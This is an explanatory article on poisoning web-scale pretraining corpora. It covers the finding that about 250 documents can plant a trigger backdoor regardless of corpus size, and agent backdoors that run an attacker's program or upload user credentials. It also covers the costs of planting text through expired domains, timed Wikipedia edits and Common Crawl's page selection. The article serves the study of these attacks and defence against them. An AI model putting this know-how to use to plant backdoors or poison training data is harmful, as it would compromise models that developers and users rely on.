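# The cost of poisoning a web-scale pretraining corpus and the cost of finding the poison

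## What is data poisoning, and why would it get easier as corpora grow?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone writes or alters part of a machine-learning model's training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, are vulnerable because they train largely on text from the public web. Anthropic, which develops Claude, notes that this text includes personal websites and blog posts, so anyone who puts a page online may be contributing to a future model.

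Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. That would make larger corpora harder to poison, because even a small percentage of a very large corpus is a great deal of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) challenged this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, finding that about 250 documents were enough at every model and corpus size they tried. If this also holds for the largest models, an attacker needs no more text as corpora grow, while the developer has more to check.

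### Pretraining, tokens and the making of a web corpus

Pretraining is the first and longest stage in building a language model. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, according to how wrong the prediction was. This happens over trillions of pieces of text. The procedure can't distinguish genuine pages from planted ones. Shorter later stages, known as fine-tuning, turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that pretraining and its follow-on stages took about 47 of the 56 days they spent training their 32-billion-parameter model.

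The pieces of text are called tokens, and each is a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary. In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) built a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 200,000 entries. Its tokens average 4.84 bytes on English web text, or a little under five characters.

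Token counts depend on the tokenizer as well as the text. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of Romanian language models, therefore gives corpus sizes in documents, words and characters, and warns against comparing token totals across papers that use different tokenizers. Sirovatka and colleagues compared five tokenizers and found that average token length differed by about 4% on English web text but by more than a third on Korean.

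A corpus is the body of text on which a model trains. Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled web pages. One of its crawls, that of January 2026, holds 2.30 billion pages, according to Purdue RCAC (2026), a university computing centre that keeps a copy. The route from web page to model has five stages. The developers of Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, published document counts along the way:

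1. Crawling: a program visits web pages and saves them, and Olmo 3's developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots.
2. Text extraction: software takes the readable text out of the saved page code and discards menus and other page furniture.
3. Filtering: rules and classifiers remove spam, adult content, text in unwanted languages and badly formed pages, which left 38.8 billion documents.
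4. Deduplication: software removes identical and nearly identical documents or passages, which left 9.7 billion.
5. Training: developers choose a mixture from what remains and train the model on it, in this case with 3.15 billion web documents in the mixture.

The last count is a little over 1% of the first. An attacker cares about a different number, the inclusion probability, which is the chance that one attempt to plant text ends with that text in the final training corpus. This chance varies widely between pages, because much of the loss is duplicates and spam, and the final selection depends on topic and quality.

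Common Crawl's share of a corpus also depends on whether one measures the available documents or the training mixture. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put it at 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, and at 100% of two other open corpora, DCLM and FineWeb. In the mixture used to train Olmo 3, Common Crawl supplied 76.1% of the tokens, because the developers gave more weight to academic papers and code.

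### Poisoned documents, backdoors and triggers

A poisoned document is one that an attacker has written or altered so that a model trained on it learns something the developer did not intend. Most of the document may be harmless. Graf and colleagues studied comments posted under other people's web pages, and the passages they inserted in a simulation averaged 37.5 words.

A backdoor is a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. The trigger is usually a word or phrase.

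Souly and colleagues built a harmless example. Their model continues English text in English, but switches to German when a certain phrase appears in the prompt. The switch to German is the backdoor, and the phrase is the trigger. The poisoned documents are the ones that taught the model to connect the two. Users who never type the phrase won't notice the backdoor, and neither will developers who run the usual tests, unless those tests include the phrase.

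The experiment that produced the figure of 250 documents aimed to make a model output gibberish after the trigger. An attacker could aim for something more harmful. Anthropic gives the example of a model that leaks sensitive data in response to a trigger, and Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present.

Some poisoning involves no trigger. Graf and colleagues trained models on passages that favoured one of two rivals, such as Citroen and Renault, then measured which one the models preferred in comparisons that were not in the training data. In this kind of attack, the attacker wants the effect to appear for every user who raises the subject. The 250-document result comes from backdoors, so applying it to this kind of influence would require separate evidence.

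### Poison rate and poison count

The poison count is the number of poisoned documents in the final training corpus. The poison rate is their share of the corpus, measured in either documents or tokens. The document rate and the token rate can differ considerably. For example, 250 poisoned documents of 1,680 tokens each, the average length in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, would make up 0.0000025% of the documents in the full Dolma 3 pool but 0.0000045% of its tokens, because they are longer than the average document there. The token rate is the lower of the two when an attacker adds a short comment to a long page, because the whole page counts as one poisoned document although the attacker wrote only a few dozen of its words.

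Earlier pretraining experiments poisoned a fixed percentage of the training data. Souly and colleagues cite work from 2024 that set it at 0.1%. Larger models usually train on more text, and a common rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla scaling, calls for about 20 tokens per parameter. At a fixed percentage, an attacker therefore needs more poisoned text for a larger model. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 15 billion tokens, or nearly nine million documents of the length just mentioned. Anthropic considers volumes of this order unrealistic, and if they were necessary, there would be little reason to worry about the largest models.

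If an attack takes a fixed number of poisoned documents, the attacker needs no more of them for a large corpus than for a small one. The attacker needs 250 documents, or 420,000 tokens, which would be about two megabytes of ordinary English. The table compares the two assumptions.

| Tokens in the training corpus | Poisoned tokens needed at a fixed rate of 0.1% | The same in documents of 1,680 tokens | Share of all tokens that 250 such documents represent |
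|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 12 million | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion | 260 million | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 15 trillion | 15 billion | about 8.9 million | 0.0000028% |
| 30 trillion | 30 billion | about 17.9 million | 0.0000014% |

The rows for 12 billion and 260 billion tokens correspond to models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters that Souly and colleagues trained. The rows for 15 and 30 trillion tokens are only calculations, for corpora about 58 and 115 times larger than the largest in the experiments.

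There is no obvious reason for the number of poisoned documents an attack needs to stay the same as corpora and models grow. A larger corpus has more clean text between poisoned documents, which should weaken their effect, but larger models learn from fewer examples. Souly and colleagues name both effects, which would produce a constant count if they roughly cancelled out.

That explanation has a weak point, because developers do not always enlarge the model along with the corpus. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens in its main stage, or about 170 tokens per parameter, whereas the main experiments used 20. When a model of moderate size trains on a very large corpus, the poison is just as diluted, but the model's size does less to offset the dilution.

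### How large corpora are now

Published corpus sizes do not all measure the same thing. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a language model built mainly for Tamil, distinguishes the tokens in a source after cleaning, the unique tokens left after exact duplicates are removed, and the tokens drawn during training, including repeats. Only the last figure describes what a model has trained on.

The distinction matters for Dolma 3, whose pool holds 9.31 trillion tokens and whose training mixture holds 5.93 trillion. To make the mixture, the developers dropped web text that scored low on quality and repeated high-scoring text up to seven times. A poisoned document in the pool might therefore never reach the model, or might reach it several times.

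FineWeb is a dataset of English web text that the company Hugging Face offers for download. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* page lists 18.5 trillion tokens for the July 2025 version, counted with the older GPT-2 tokenizer, but this doesn't show that any model has trained on all of them. Hugging Face removed duplicates within each crawl but not across crawls, so a page that stayed online for years can appear more than once.

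| Corpus or model | Tokens | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 pool (December 2025) | 9.31 trillion | Cleaned and deduplicated text available for selection | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Dolma 3 Mix (December 2025) | 5.93 trillion | Main pretraining mixture for Olmo 3, repeats included | Ettinger and colleagues |
| FineWeb 1.4.0 (July 2025) | 18.5 trillion | Cleaned dataset on offer | Hugging Face |
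| Trinity Large (February 2026) | 17 trillion | Tokens trained on | Sirovatka and colleagues |
| Trinity Mini and Trinity Nano (February 2026) | 10 trillion each | Tokens trained on | Sirovatka and colleagues |
| Neurograf v1 (October 2026) | 131 billion | Tokens trained on | *Neurograf v1* |

None of these figures is a count of raw text. The closest is the 252.6 billion documents that the Olmo 3 developers started with. The Trinity models were trained on a mixture of selected web text and synthetic text (text generated by other models), so their totals overstate how much came directly from the web.

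Two further figures are secondhand. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), citing the developers of SmolLM3, reports that this small open model was trained on 8 trillion tokens in the first stage and 3.2 trillion in later ones. Ettinger and colleagues say that Qwen 3, a comparable model from the Chinese company Alibaba, used roughly six times as many tokens as their own model, which would be about 36 trillion. The 30-trillion row in the earlier table is therefore realistic.

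Pretraining corpora are growing. The first version of *Dolma* (2024) held three trillion tokens, about a third of the present pool. FineWeb began with 15 trillion tokens from 96 crawl snapshots, and the six crawls from January to June 2025 account for about one trillion of its current total. However, outsiders know little about the training data of many well-known models. Hugging Face noted that the pretraining datasets of Llama 3 and Mixtral were not public, though anyone could download the models.

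Trinity Large, the largest training run in the table, used about 130 times as many tokens as Neurograf v1, the smallest. If poisoning requires a fixed share of the training data, an attacker would need about 130 times as much text to poison Trinity Large, but if it requires a fixed number of documents, the same 250 would be enough for either model.

### A flat cost for the attacker, a growing burden for the defender

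The claim that poisoning gets easier as corpora grow has two parts, and each needs its own evidence.

The attacker's cost does not depend directly on the size of the corpus. According to Graf and colleagues, an attacker who wants *n* poisoned documents in the final corpus must make about *n*/*p* attempts, where *p* is the probability that any one attempt is included. If each attempt costs *c*, the total cost is about *c* × *n*/*p*. Corpus size could still affect these quantities. Stricter filtering would lower *p* and raise the total cost, while accepting more of the web to get enough text would raise *p* and reduce the cost.

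The experiments of Souly and colleagues bear only on *n*. Anthropic, several of whose researchers took part in them, concedes that the attacker's main difficulty was always getting chosen text into a training set, rather than the number of documents. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. A constant *n* makes poisoning a large model easier than the fixed-rate assumption implied, and easier relative to the defender's task, but the absolute cost falls only if *c* or *p* moves in the attacker's favour.

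The work of examining every document for poison grows roughly in proportion to the number of documents. Among the 9.7 billion web documents left after deduplication for Olmo 3, 250 poisoned ones would be one in 39 million. If the corpus doubled, the same 250 would be half as large a share, and the defender would have twice as many documents to examine. But the defender may not have to search document by document. Souly and colleagues found, for instance, that further training on clean text slowly weakened their German-language backdoor, and such training does not require finding the poison first.

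Anthropic goes further and regards poisoning as somewhat favourable to defenders, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text before defenders inspect the data and the finished model. Defenders have this advantage only if they can find a few hundred poisoned documents in a web-scale corpus, or detect the backdoor those documents leave in the model.

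## Does the number of poisoned documents needed really stay flat?

There is good evidence that the number stays flat for simple backdoors in models of up to 13 billion parameters. There is much less evidence for larger corpora and more complicated behaviours, and it does not cover attacks that aim to make a model worse in general. Most of the evidence comes from Souly and colleagues, in a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

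### The main experiment

Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and poison count with three different random seeds, which produced 72 models.

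Anthropic says the study used gibberish as the triggered behaviour because researchers can measure it easily and as soon as pretraining ends. To measure a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, they would first have to fine-tune the model to write code.

The measure was perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is to a model. For a text of *N* tokens it is

exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ ),

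where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the *i*-th token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. An increase of more than 50 already means clearly degraded text. Without the trigger, perplexity stayed at about 50 or below in every model.

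With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at all four model sizes. The figures in the last two columns are approximate because they come from Anthropic's charts.

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Point in training at which perplexity starts to rise | Increase in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 75% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 45% | 410 to 520 |
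| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 55 to 60% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 55 to 60% | 400 to 500 |

The concentration of poison in the largest model's training data was less than a twentieth of that in the smallest model's, yet the backdoor was stronger in the largest model. If the poison rate decided success, the backdoor would have been weaker there. The 600-million-parameter model responded latest and most weakly, so "near-constant", the wording in the paper's title, is more accurate than "constant".

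With 500 documents, the differences between sizes almost disappeared. All four models began to respond roughly a quarter to a half of the way through training and finished with increases of 355 to 460. No model acquired the backdoor with 100 documents.

Plotting the same results against the number of poisoned documents a model has seen shows when the attack starts to work. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models began to respond after about 100 to 125 documents, the 2-billion model after 100 to 200, and the 600-million model after 150 to 250. A run with only 100 documents therefore ended just before the effect would have appeared. Souly and colleagues tried no count between 100 and 250, so 250 is the smallest number they found to work, but the true minimum may be lower.

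The runs on half and double the usual text isolate the effect of corpus size because they keep the model size fixed. In the other runs, larger models also trained on more text. The 600-million-parameter model trained on 6, 12 and 24 billion tokens, and the backdoor appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents each time. The 2-billion-parameter model gave the same result.

### Other models and other backdoors

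Souly and colleagues repeated the test with the German-switching backdoor on Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints (copies saved during training). They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter model on poisoned batches from three checkpoints, saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training batches. Given the size of a Pythia batch, the earliest checkpoint had seen about 73 billion tokens of clean text and the last about 298 billion. All three switched to German reliably after about four poisoned batches.

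Four such batches hold about 4,100 poisoned samples, far more than 250. Part of the reason may be that every sample in them was poisoned, since models in further runs needed more poisoned samples when each batch contained a higher share of them. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of training steps containing poison matters as well as the number of samples. So the Pythia runs support the claim that the amount of clean text hardly matters, but not 250 as a general figure.

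The fine-tuning experiments varied the amount of clean data more widely for a single model, with training sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the language-switching backdoor. That attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% success rate at every training-set size. Most results at 100,000 examples come from one run each, because those runs cost more.

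They then searched for a simple formula that would fit these results. For GPT-3.5 Turbo it was

success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*),

where *n* is the size of the training set and *β* is the number of poisoned examples. As *β* grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 100%. Solving for *β* shows that the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only about five. The formula for Pythia did not contain *n* at all. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit equally well, and that small changes to the data could produce a different one.

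Training settings made more difference than the amount of clean data. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. When Souly and colleagues raised it sixteenfold for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass an 80% attack success rate fell from 90 to 20, with the same size training set. An attacker normally doesn't know the developer's settings, so they can't easily predict the number needed for a particular model, even if that number stays flat as corpora grow.

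### How far the result has to stretch

The main experiment used corpora of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, a range of about 43-fold. Applying the result to 15 trillion tokens means extrapolating by a further factor of 58, more than the range Souly and colleagues tested.

Within the tested range, the number of documents needed can have risen by a factor of 2.5 at most, since 100 failed everywhere and 250 succeeded everywhere. If it did rise by that much, and kept rising as the same power of corpus size, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would take about 670 documents and one of 30 trillion about 790, far fewer than the millions that a fixed rate of 0.1% would require. These estimates assume that the same pattern continues beyond the tested range, which the experiments cannot confirm.

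There is less evidence about models that train on far more text than they need for their size. In their pretraining experiments, Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean text for a given model size by only about a factor of four. No model trained on more than about 43 tokens per parameter, a quarter of the figure for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model.

Anthropic says it is unclear whether the trend will hold for much larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code or bypassing safety guardrails. Earlier researchers found these behaviours harder to implant than gibberish. In the paper, Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data, and suggest studying backdoors in agents. They also did not establish whether their backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that commercial models go through.

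### Tests with more complex behaviour

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by running commands or using other software. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on web text from FineWeb, then fine-tuned them on clean data to work as command-line agents. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program the attacker chose. Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando worked on both this study and the 2025 one, so the two teams are not fully independent.

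In the main runs, poison made up 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens. Hu and colleagues gave each finished agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted a success if the harmful command appeared at least once. They tested two triggers, a rare string and an ordinary file path that could appear in a user's own request. With the file path, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. The corpus and the amount of poison were the same each time, so the increase came with model size. With the rare string, the largest model averaged only 10.5%, and single runs ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

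A rate of 0.1% meant roughly half a million documents. Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller numbers, training one model for each setting. The table gives the success rates after the last stage of fine-tuning.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% (both triggers) | 0% (both triggers) | 0% (ordinary trigger) |
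| 2,500 | 0.1% (rare), 0% (ordinary) | 0% (ordinary) | 1.4% (rare) |
| 50,000 | 0.6% (rare) | 20.8% (rare) | 0.8% (rare) |

So 250 documents were not enough for this backdoor at any size. But the documents were short, with the published rates implying an average of about 200 tokens each. At that length, 250 documents held about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the amount that Souly and colleagues used. The runs with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, are a fairer comparison, and even in those the backdoor fired on at most 1.4% of prompts.

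The difference has two possible explanations, which the experiment does not separate. Models may need more examples to learn to run a particular command in response to a trigger than to learn to produce gibberish. Or the models may have learned the behaviour and then lost most of it in fine-tuning, which the models in the gibberish experiment never went through. Testing before fine-tuning would not show which explanation is right, because a model that has not yet learned to act as an agent seldom produces the command anyway.

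These results also don't show that the count rises with the size of the corpus. To test that, researchers would have to find a number of documents that works reliably in one corpus, then enlarge the corpus while keeping that number fixed. The runs with 50,000 documents come closest, but their success rates rise and then fall as the corpus grows. With one run per setting and such wide variation between runs, that pattern could easily be chance. Hu and colleagues do show that a finding of 250 documents for one backdoor can't be carried over to another.

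In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about fine-tuning. Their backdoor made an agent upload the user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, each time with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests.

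No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples passed that mark, and success became common only from about 1,000. The share of poisoned examples did not predict the outcome. In one setting, 750 poisoned examples made up 49% of the training set and the backdoor still failed. Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the count decides success, as Souly and colleagues also found. The support for a flat count is weaker than it appears, because the clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the earlier fine-tuning experiments. The result is more informative about how many poisoned examples are needed. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch languages from fewer than 100 examples, while this backdoor took around ten times as many.

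Near the threshold, the outcome depended heavily on chance. Four runs with identical data but different random seeds ended with attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%, although their training losses (the usual measure of how well a model fits its data) were almost the same. An attacker who plants just enough poison may therefore fail, and would have to plant more to be confident of success.

The share of poisoned examples did matter for keeping the backdoor hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, the backdoor fired on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger in 31 of the 36 models that had one installed. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 models met that threshold. Clean documents will always outnumber a few hundred poisoned ones in a web-scale pretraining corpus, so this limit affects attackers who control a fine-tuning set, not those who post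 text online.

### Making a model worse in general

All these experiments concern behaviour that appears after a trigger. An attacker might instead want to lower the quality of everything a model writes, and there the poison rate does seem to matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether some of the training data was corrupted. They then compared the perplexity of the two models on clean text that neither had seen. In this use, higher perplexity means that a model predicts ordinary text less well. They define the damage at poison rate *ε* as

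Δ(*ε*) = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1,

and found that it approximately follows a power law, Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*.

If an attacker plants *k* tokens in a corpus of *N* tokens, the poisoning rate is *k*/*N* and the damage is proportional to (*k*/*N*)^*a*. A larger corpus therefore dilutes the poison, and the attacker has to plant proportionally more to do the same damage. As an illustration, growing the corpus 1,250-fold, from 12 billion to 15 trillion tokens, would reduce the damage from a fixed amount of poison by a factor of 1,250 if *a* were 1, and by a factor of about 35 if *a* were 0.5. Halder and colleagues found that both *C* and *a* change as training proceeds and as models get larger, so the law does not give a reliable forecast for a corpus of trillions of tokens.

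They also ask why the exponent is not a whole number, since standard theory predicts 2. Training on slightly corrupted data shifts the best parameter values in proportion to *ε*. At the clean optimum, a small shift in any direction barely changes the loss on clean text, so the damage grows with the square of the shift, and hence with *ε*². This argument requires the loss to vary smoothly with the poison rate, so a fractional exponent suggests that something in training breaks that smoothness.

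Halder and colleagues propose that rare, extreme examples are responsible. In their simplified regression model, limiting the influence of extreme examples keeps out some of the poison but also discards useful information. The limit that best balances these two effects produces a fractional exponent that depends on *q*, which describes how rare extreme examples are. When the number of parameters grows in step with the number of examples, the exponent is *q*/(*q* + 2). When examples are far more plentiful than parameters, it is 2 − 2/*q*. For *q* = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1. Their simulations of the regression model match both formulas, but the link to language models is a hypothesis.

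None of this contradicts the finding that the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stays flat, because the two kinds of experiment measure different things. Halder and colleagues used larger shares of poison than backdoor researchers do, and did not test for triggered behaviour. A backdoor has almost no effect on general quality. Souly and colleagues found that poisoning did not significantly change their Pythia model's results on standard benchmarks. The largest models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5% on such benchmarks with poison and 58.3% without it.

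Attempts to shift a model's opinions without a trigger fall between the two. Graf and colleagues set the poison at 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of tokens and measured how often a model preferred the favoured rival. In their smallest model, which had 65 million parameters, the preference rose from 55.3% without poison to 58.3%, 64.8% and 73.9% at the three rates. The increase was gradual, without the sudden onset that Souly and colleagues saw. Before any fine-tuning, the shift at a given rate was roughly the same in larger models. But when the amount of training text is fixed, raising the rate also raises the number of poisoned documents, so these figures do not show whether an attacker would have to maintain the rate or the number as the corpus grows.

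## How does an attacker's text get into a web crawl, and what does it cost?

Writing the text costs almost nothing. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' main experiment were mostly random tokens, and a short script could produce them in seconds. Getting the documents into a crawl is harder. Souly and colleagues assumed that an attacker can already alter the training data, and relied on an earlier paper for the claim that this is realistic.

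*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to get chosen material into a dataset, one using expired domain names and the other using Wikipedia. Both work because a web page can change between the time it is checked and the time it is copied.

### Expired domains

Many image datasets contain only links to images, with a caption for each. Anyone training on such a dataset has to download the images from the original websites. LAION-400M, which covers about 408 million captioned images, works this way.

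An attacker can exploit expired domain names. If an owner stops paying for a domain, anyone can register it and put a different image at the old address. Everyone who downloads the dataset's images afterwards gets the replacement, and the dataset's makers won't notice because they finished collecting long ago.

Carlini and colleagues checked the domains in ten datasets and looked up what the expired ones would cost. In each dataset, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images for $60 a year, or about 41,000 images in LAION-400M. To see whether people still downloaded these datasets, they bought six expired domains from each, returned only error messages and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that a real attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of such an attack and found none.

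The $60 figure does not apply to text corpora, so 250 documents cannot be priced at its rate of about 0.15 cents per image, which would total less than 40 cents. The $60 buys guaranteed inclusion in every later download of a dataset distributed as a list of links, but Common Crawl, FineWeb and Dolma supply the text itself. Once the crawler has saved a page, changes to the website cannot alter the saved copy. Someone who buys an expired domain can change only what later crawls collect, and has no guarantee that a later crawl will fetch the page or that a developer will keep it.

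### Wikipedia snapshots

Wikipedia's editors revert most vandalism quickly, so a malicious edit made at a random time seldom reaches a training set. But developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, and the snapshot software copies articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider could usually predict to within about half an hour when the software would copy a given article. An edit made shortly before then would stay in the snapshot even if editors soon removed it from the live page.

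Using public records and making no edits themselves, the researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the articles in an English Wikipedia snapshot. The estimate allows for edits that fail because they come after the software has copied the article, or because editors revert them before it does. The estimate was higher in 22 of the 35 other languages they examined, with a maximum of 25.3%.

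Carlini and colleagues call the 6.5% conservative because they made pessimistic assumptions about timing and allowed only one try per article. But it is closer to an upper limit on what an attacker would achieve, because it leaves out bans and limits on how fast a user can edit, which they expect would keep the real figure lower. If 6.5% of edits succeed, 250 poisoned articles would take about 3,850 edits, which would be hard to hide from Wikipedia's editors.

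### Fixes since 2023

The remedy for expired domains is a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file changes. A downloader can compare each image's hash with the original hash and discard images that don't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets, including LAION-400M, began to publish hashes. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool.

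Checking images against their original hashes rejects many that were altered harmlessly, which helps to explain why the check is optional. Carlini and colleagues tried it on a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. About 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, because websites often resize or re-encode images. A user who required a match would lose more than half of the available images. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared still had no hashes.

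For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot by a day so that it could include editors' corrections. They estimated that a one-day delay would cut the vandalism in a snapshot to a fifth. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but the paper does not report that they changed the procedure.

Neither remedy works for Common Crawl. Carlini and colleagues point out that it has no trusted original to compare a page with, and no moderators to revert bad edits. An attacker's chance of getting text into the crawl depends first on which pages the crawler fetches.

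### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Each crawl covers only part of the web. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains. Common Crawl's map of links between websites for June to August 2026 contains 119.7 million domains. The August crawl therefore captured pages from just over a quarter of the domains on the map, though some of the others may no longer work.

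Sebastian Nagel of Common Crawl summarised the selection method in *URL seeds?* (2024), a forum exchange between Allison and Nagel. It is a stratified sample, in which each registered domain forms its own group and the domain's rank determines how many of its pages the crawler may take. The rank comes from harmonic centrality, which Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* defines for a domain *v* as

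*H*(*v*) = Σ 1/*d*(*v*, *u*),

where the sum runs over all other domains *u*, and *d* is the number of links on the shortest path between the two. A domain one link away from 1,000 others and two links away from another 10,000 would score 1,000 + 5,000 = 6,000. A domain with no path to any other scores zero. Common Crawl considers this measure harder to inflate with artificial links than PageRank, an older measure that gives a site credit according to the importance of the sites linking to it.

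The crawler finds new pages by following links and by reading sitemaps, which are site owners' published lists of pages. *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?* (Behrendt and Thompson, 2022) reports that Common Crawl's engineers said they sampled sitemap links only for "important" domains. A page's distance from its site's home page can also matter. According to *June 2017 crawl archive now available* (Nagel, 2017), one earlier crawl added 500 million new addresses within three links of the home pages of the 40 million most popular hosts, as well as 300 million from sitemaps.

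Each crawl fetches only some of the known pages. Common Crawl (2026) explains that its crawler returns less and less often to pages that seldom change, which leaves room for new pages and for those that change frequently. About a third of the addresses in the August 2026 crawl were new to the archive. In the June crawl, 479 million of 2.10 billion pages, or 23%, were new (Common Crawl, *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). Many of the new pages in both crawls may be on sites that were already in the archive.

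The overlap between crawls shows how regularly the crawler returns to the same domains. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, three of Common Crawl's own engineers, treated each crawl as a draw from an urn of eligible domains. In their simplest model, the crawler samples a share *c* of the urn each time, and a share *α* of the domains survives until the next crawl. The fraction of one crawl that reappears *t* crawls later is then

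*g*(*t*) = *c* × *α*^*t*.

No single pair of values fitted the crawls from 2020 to 2025. The fit improved when Paris and colleagues split the urn into a permanent core of domains, which the crawler captures every time, and the remaining domains, which appear in some crawls but not others. The core made up about 40% of the domains.

By one estimate, a crawl captures about 78% of eligible domains. If every domain had that chance in each crawl, one that stayed online would have about a 1% chance of being missed three times in a row. An obscure domain would probably be missed more often, because Paris and colleagues found that domains outside the core do not all behave alike. The estimate also leaves out domains that the crawler's rules exclude, and it counts a domain as captured even if the crawler took a single page.

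### A new site and an established one

A new site that nobody links to is very unlikely to be crawled under these rules, because the crawler has no link to follow to it and its harmonic centrality is zero or close to it. If other sites begin to link to it, the crawler may find it, but will still fetch few pages if its rank is low. The August 2026 crawl averaged about 65 pages per captured domain, and low-ranked domains presumably got fewer. An attacker who relies on obscure sites would therefore need several of them to fit 250 pages, and couldn't spread the cost of one site over all the documents.

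An established site gets a larger allowance, and if it belongs to the core, the crawler visits it every time. But that doesn't make any particular page likely to be included. Common Crawl notes that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented, because the crawler obeys their restrictions and avoids overloading their servers. In the exchange with Behrendt and Thompson, Nagel said that a crawl held a few hundred thousand pages from YouTube, which he called "a ridiculously small fraction of the site's content".

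An attacker who doesn't control an established site would have to break in, buy it or post in a section open to the public, such as the comments under an article. An attacker who posts comments doesn't have to build a site's reputation, but moderators can delete the comments.

### Crawler blocking and the laboratories' own crawlers

Website owners can keep a crawler out by naming it in a file called robots.txt, which well-behaved crawlers obey voluntarily, or by having their network provider refuse its requests. In *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit*, a Common Crawl guide for website owners, Burns (2026) warns that the default settings of network providers and firewalls now block AI crawlers without the owner noticing.

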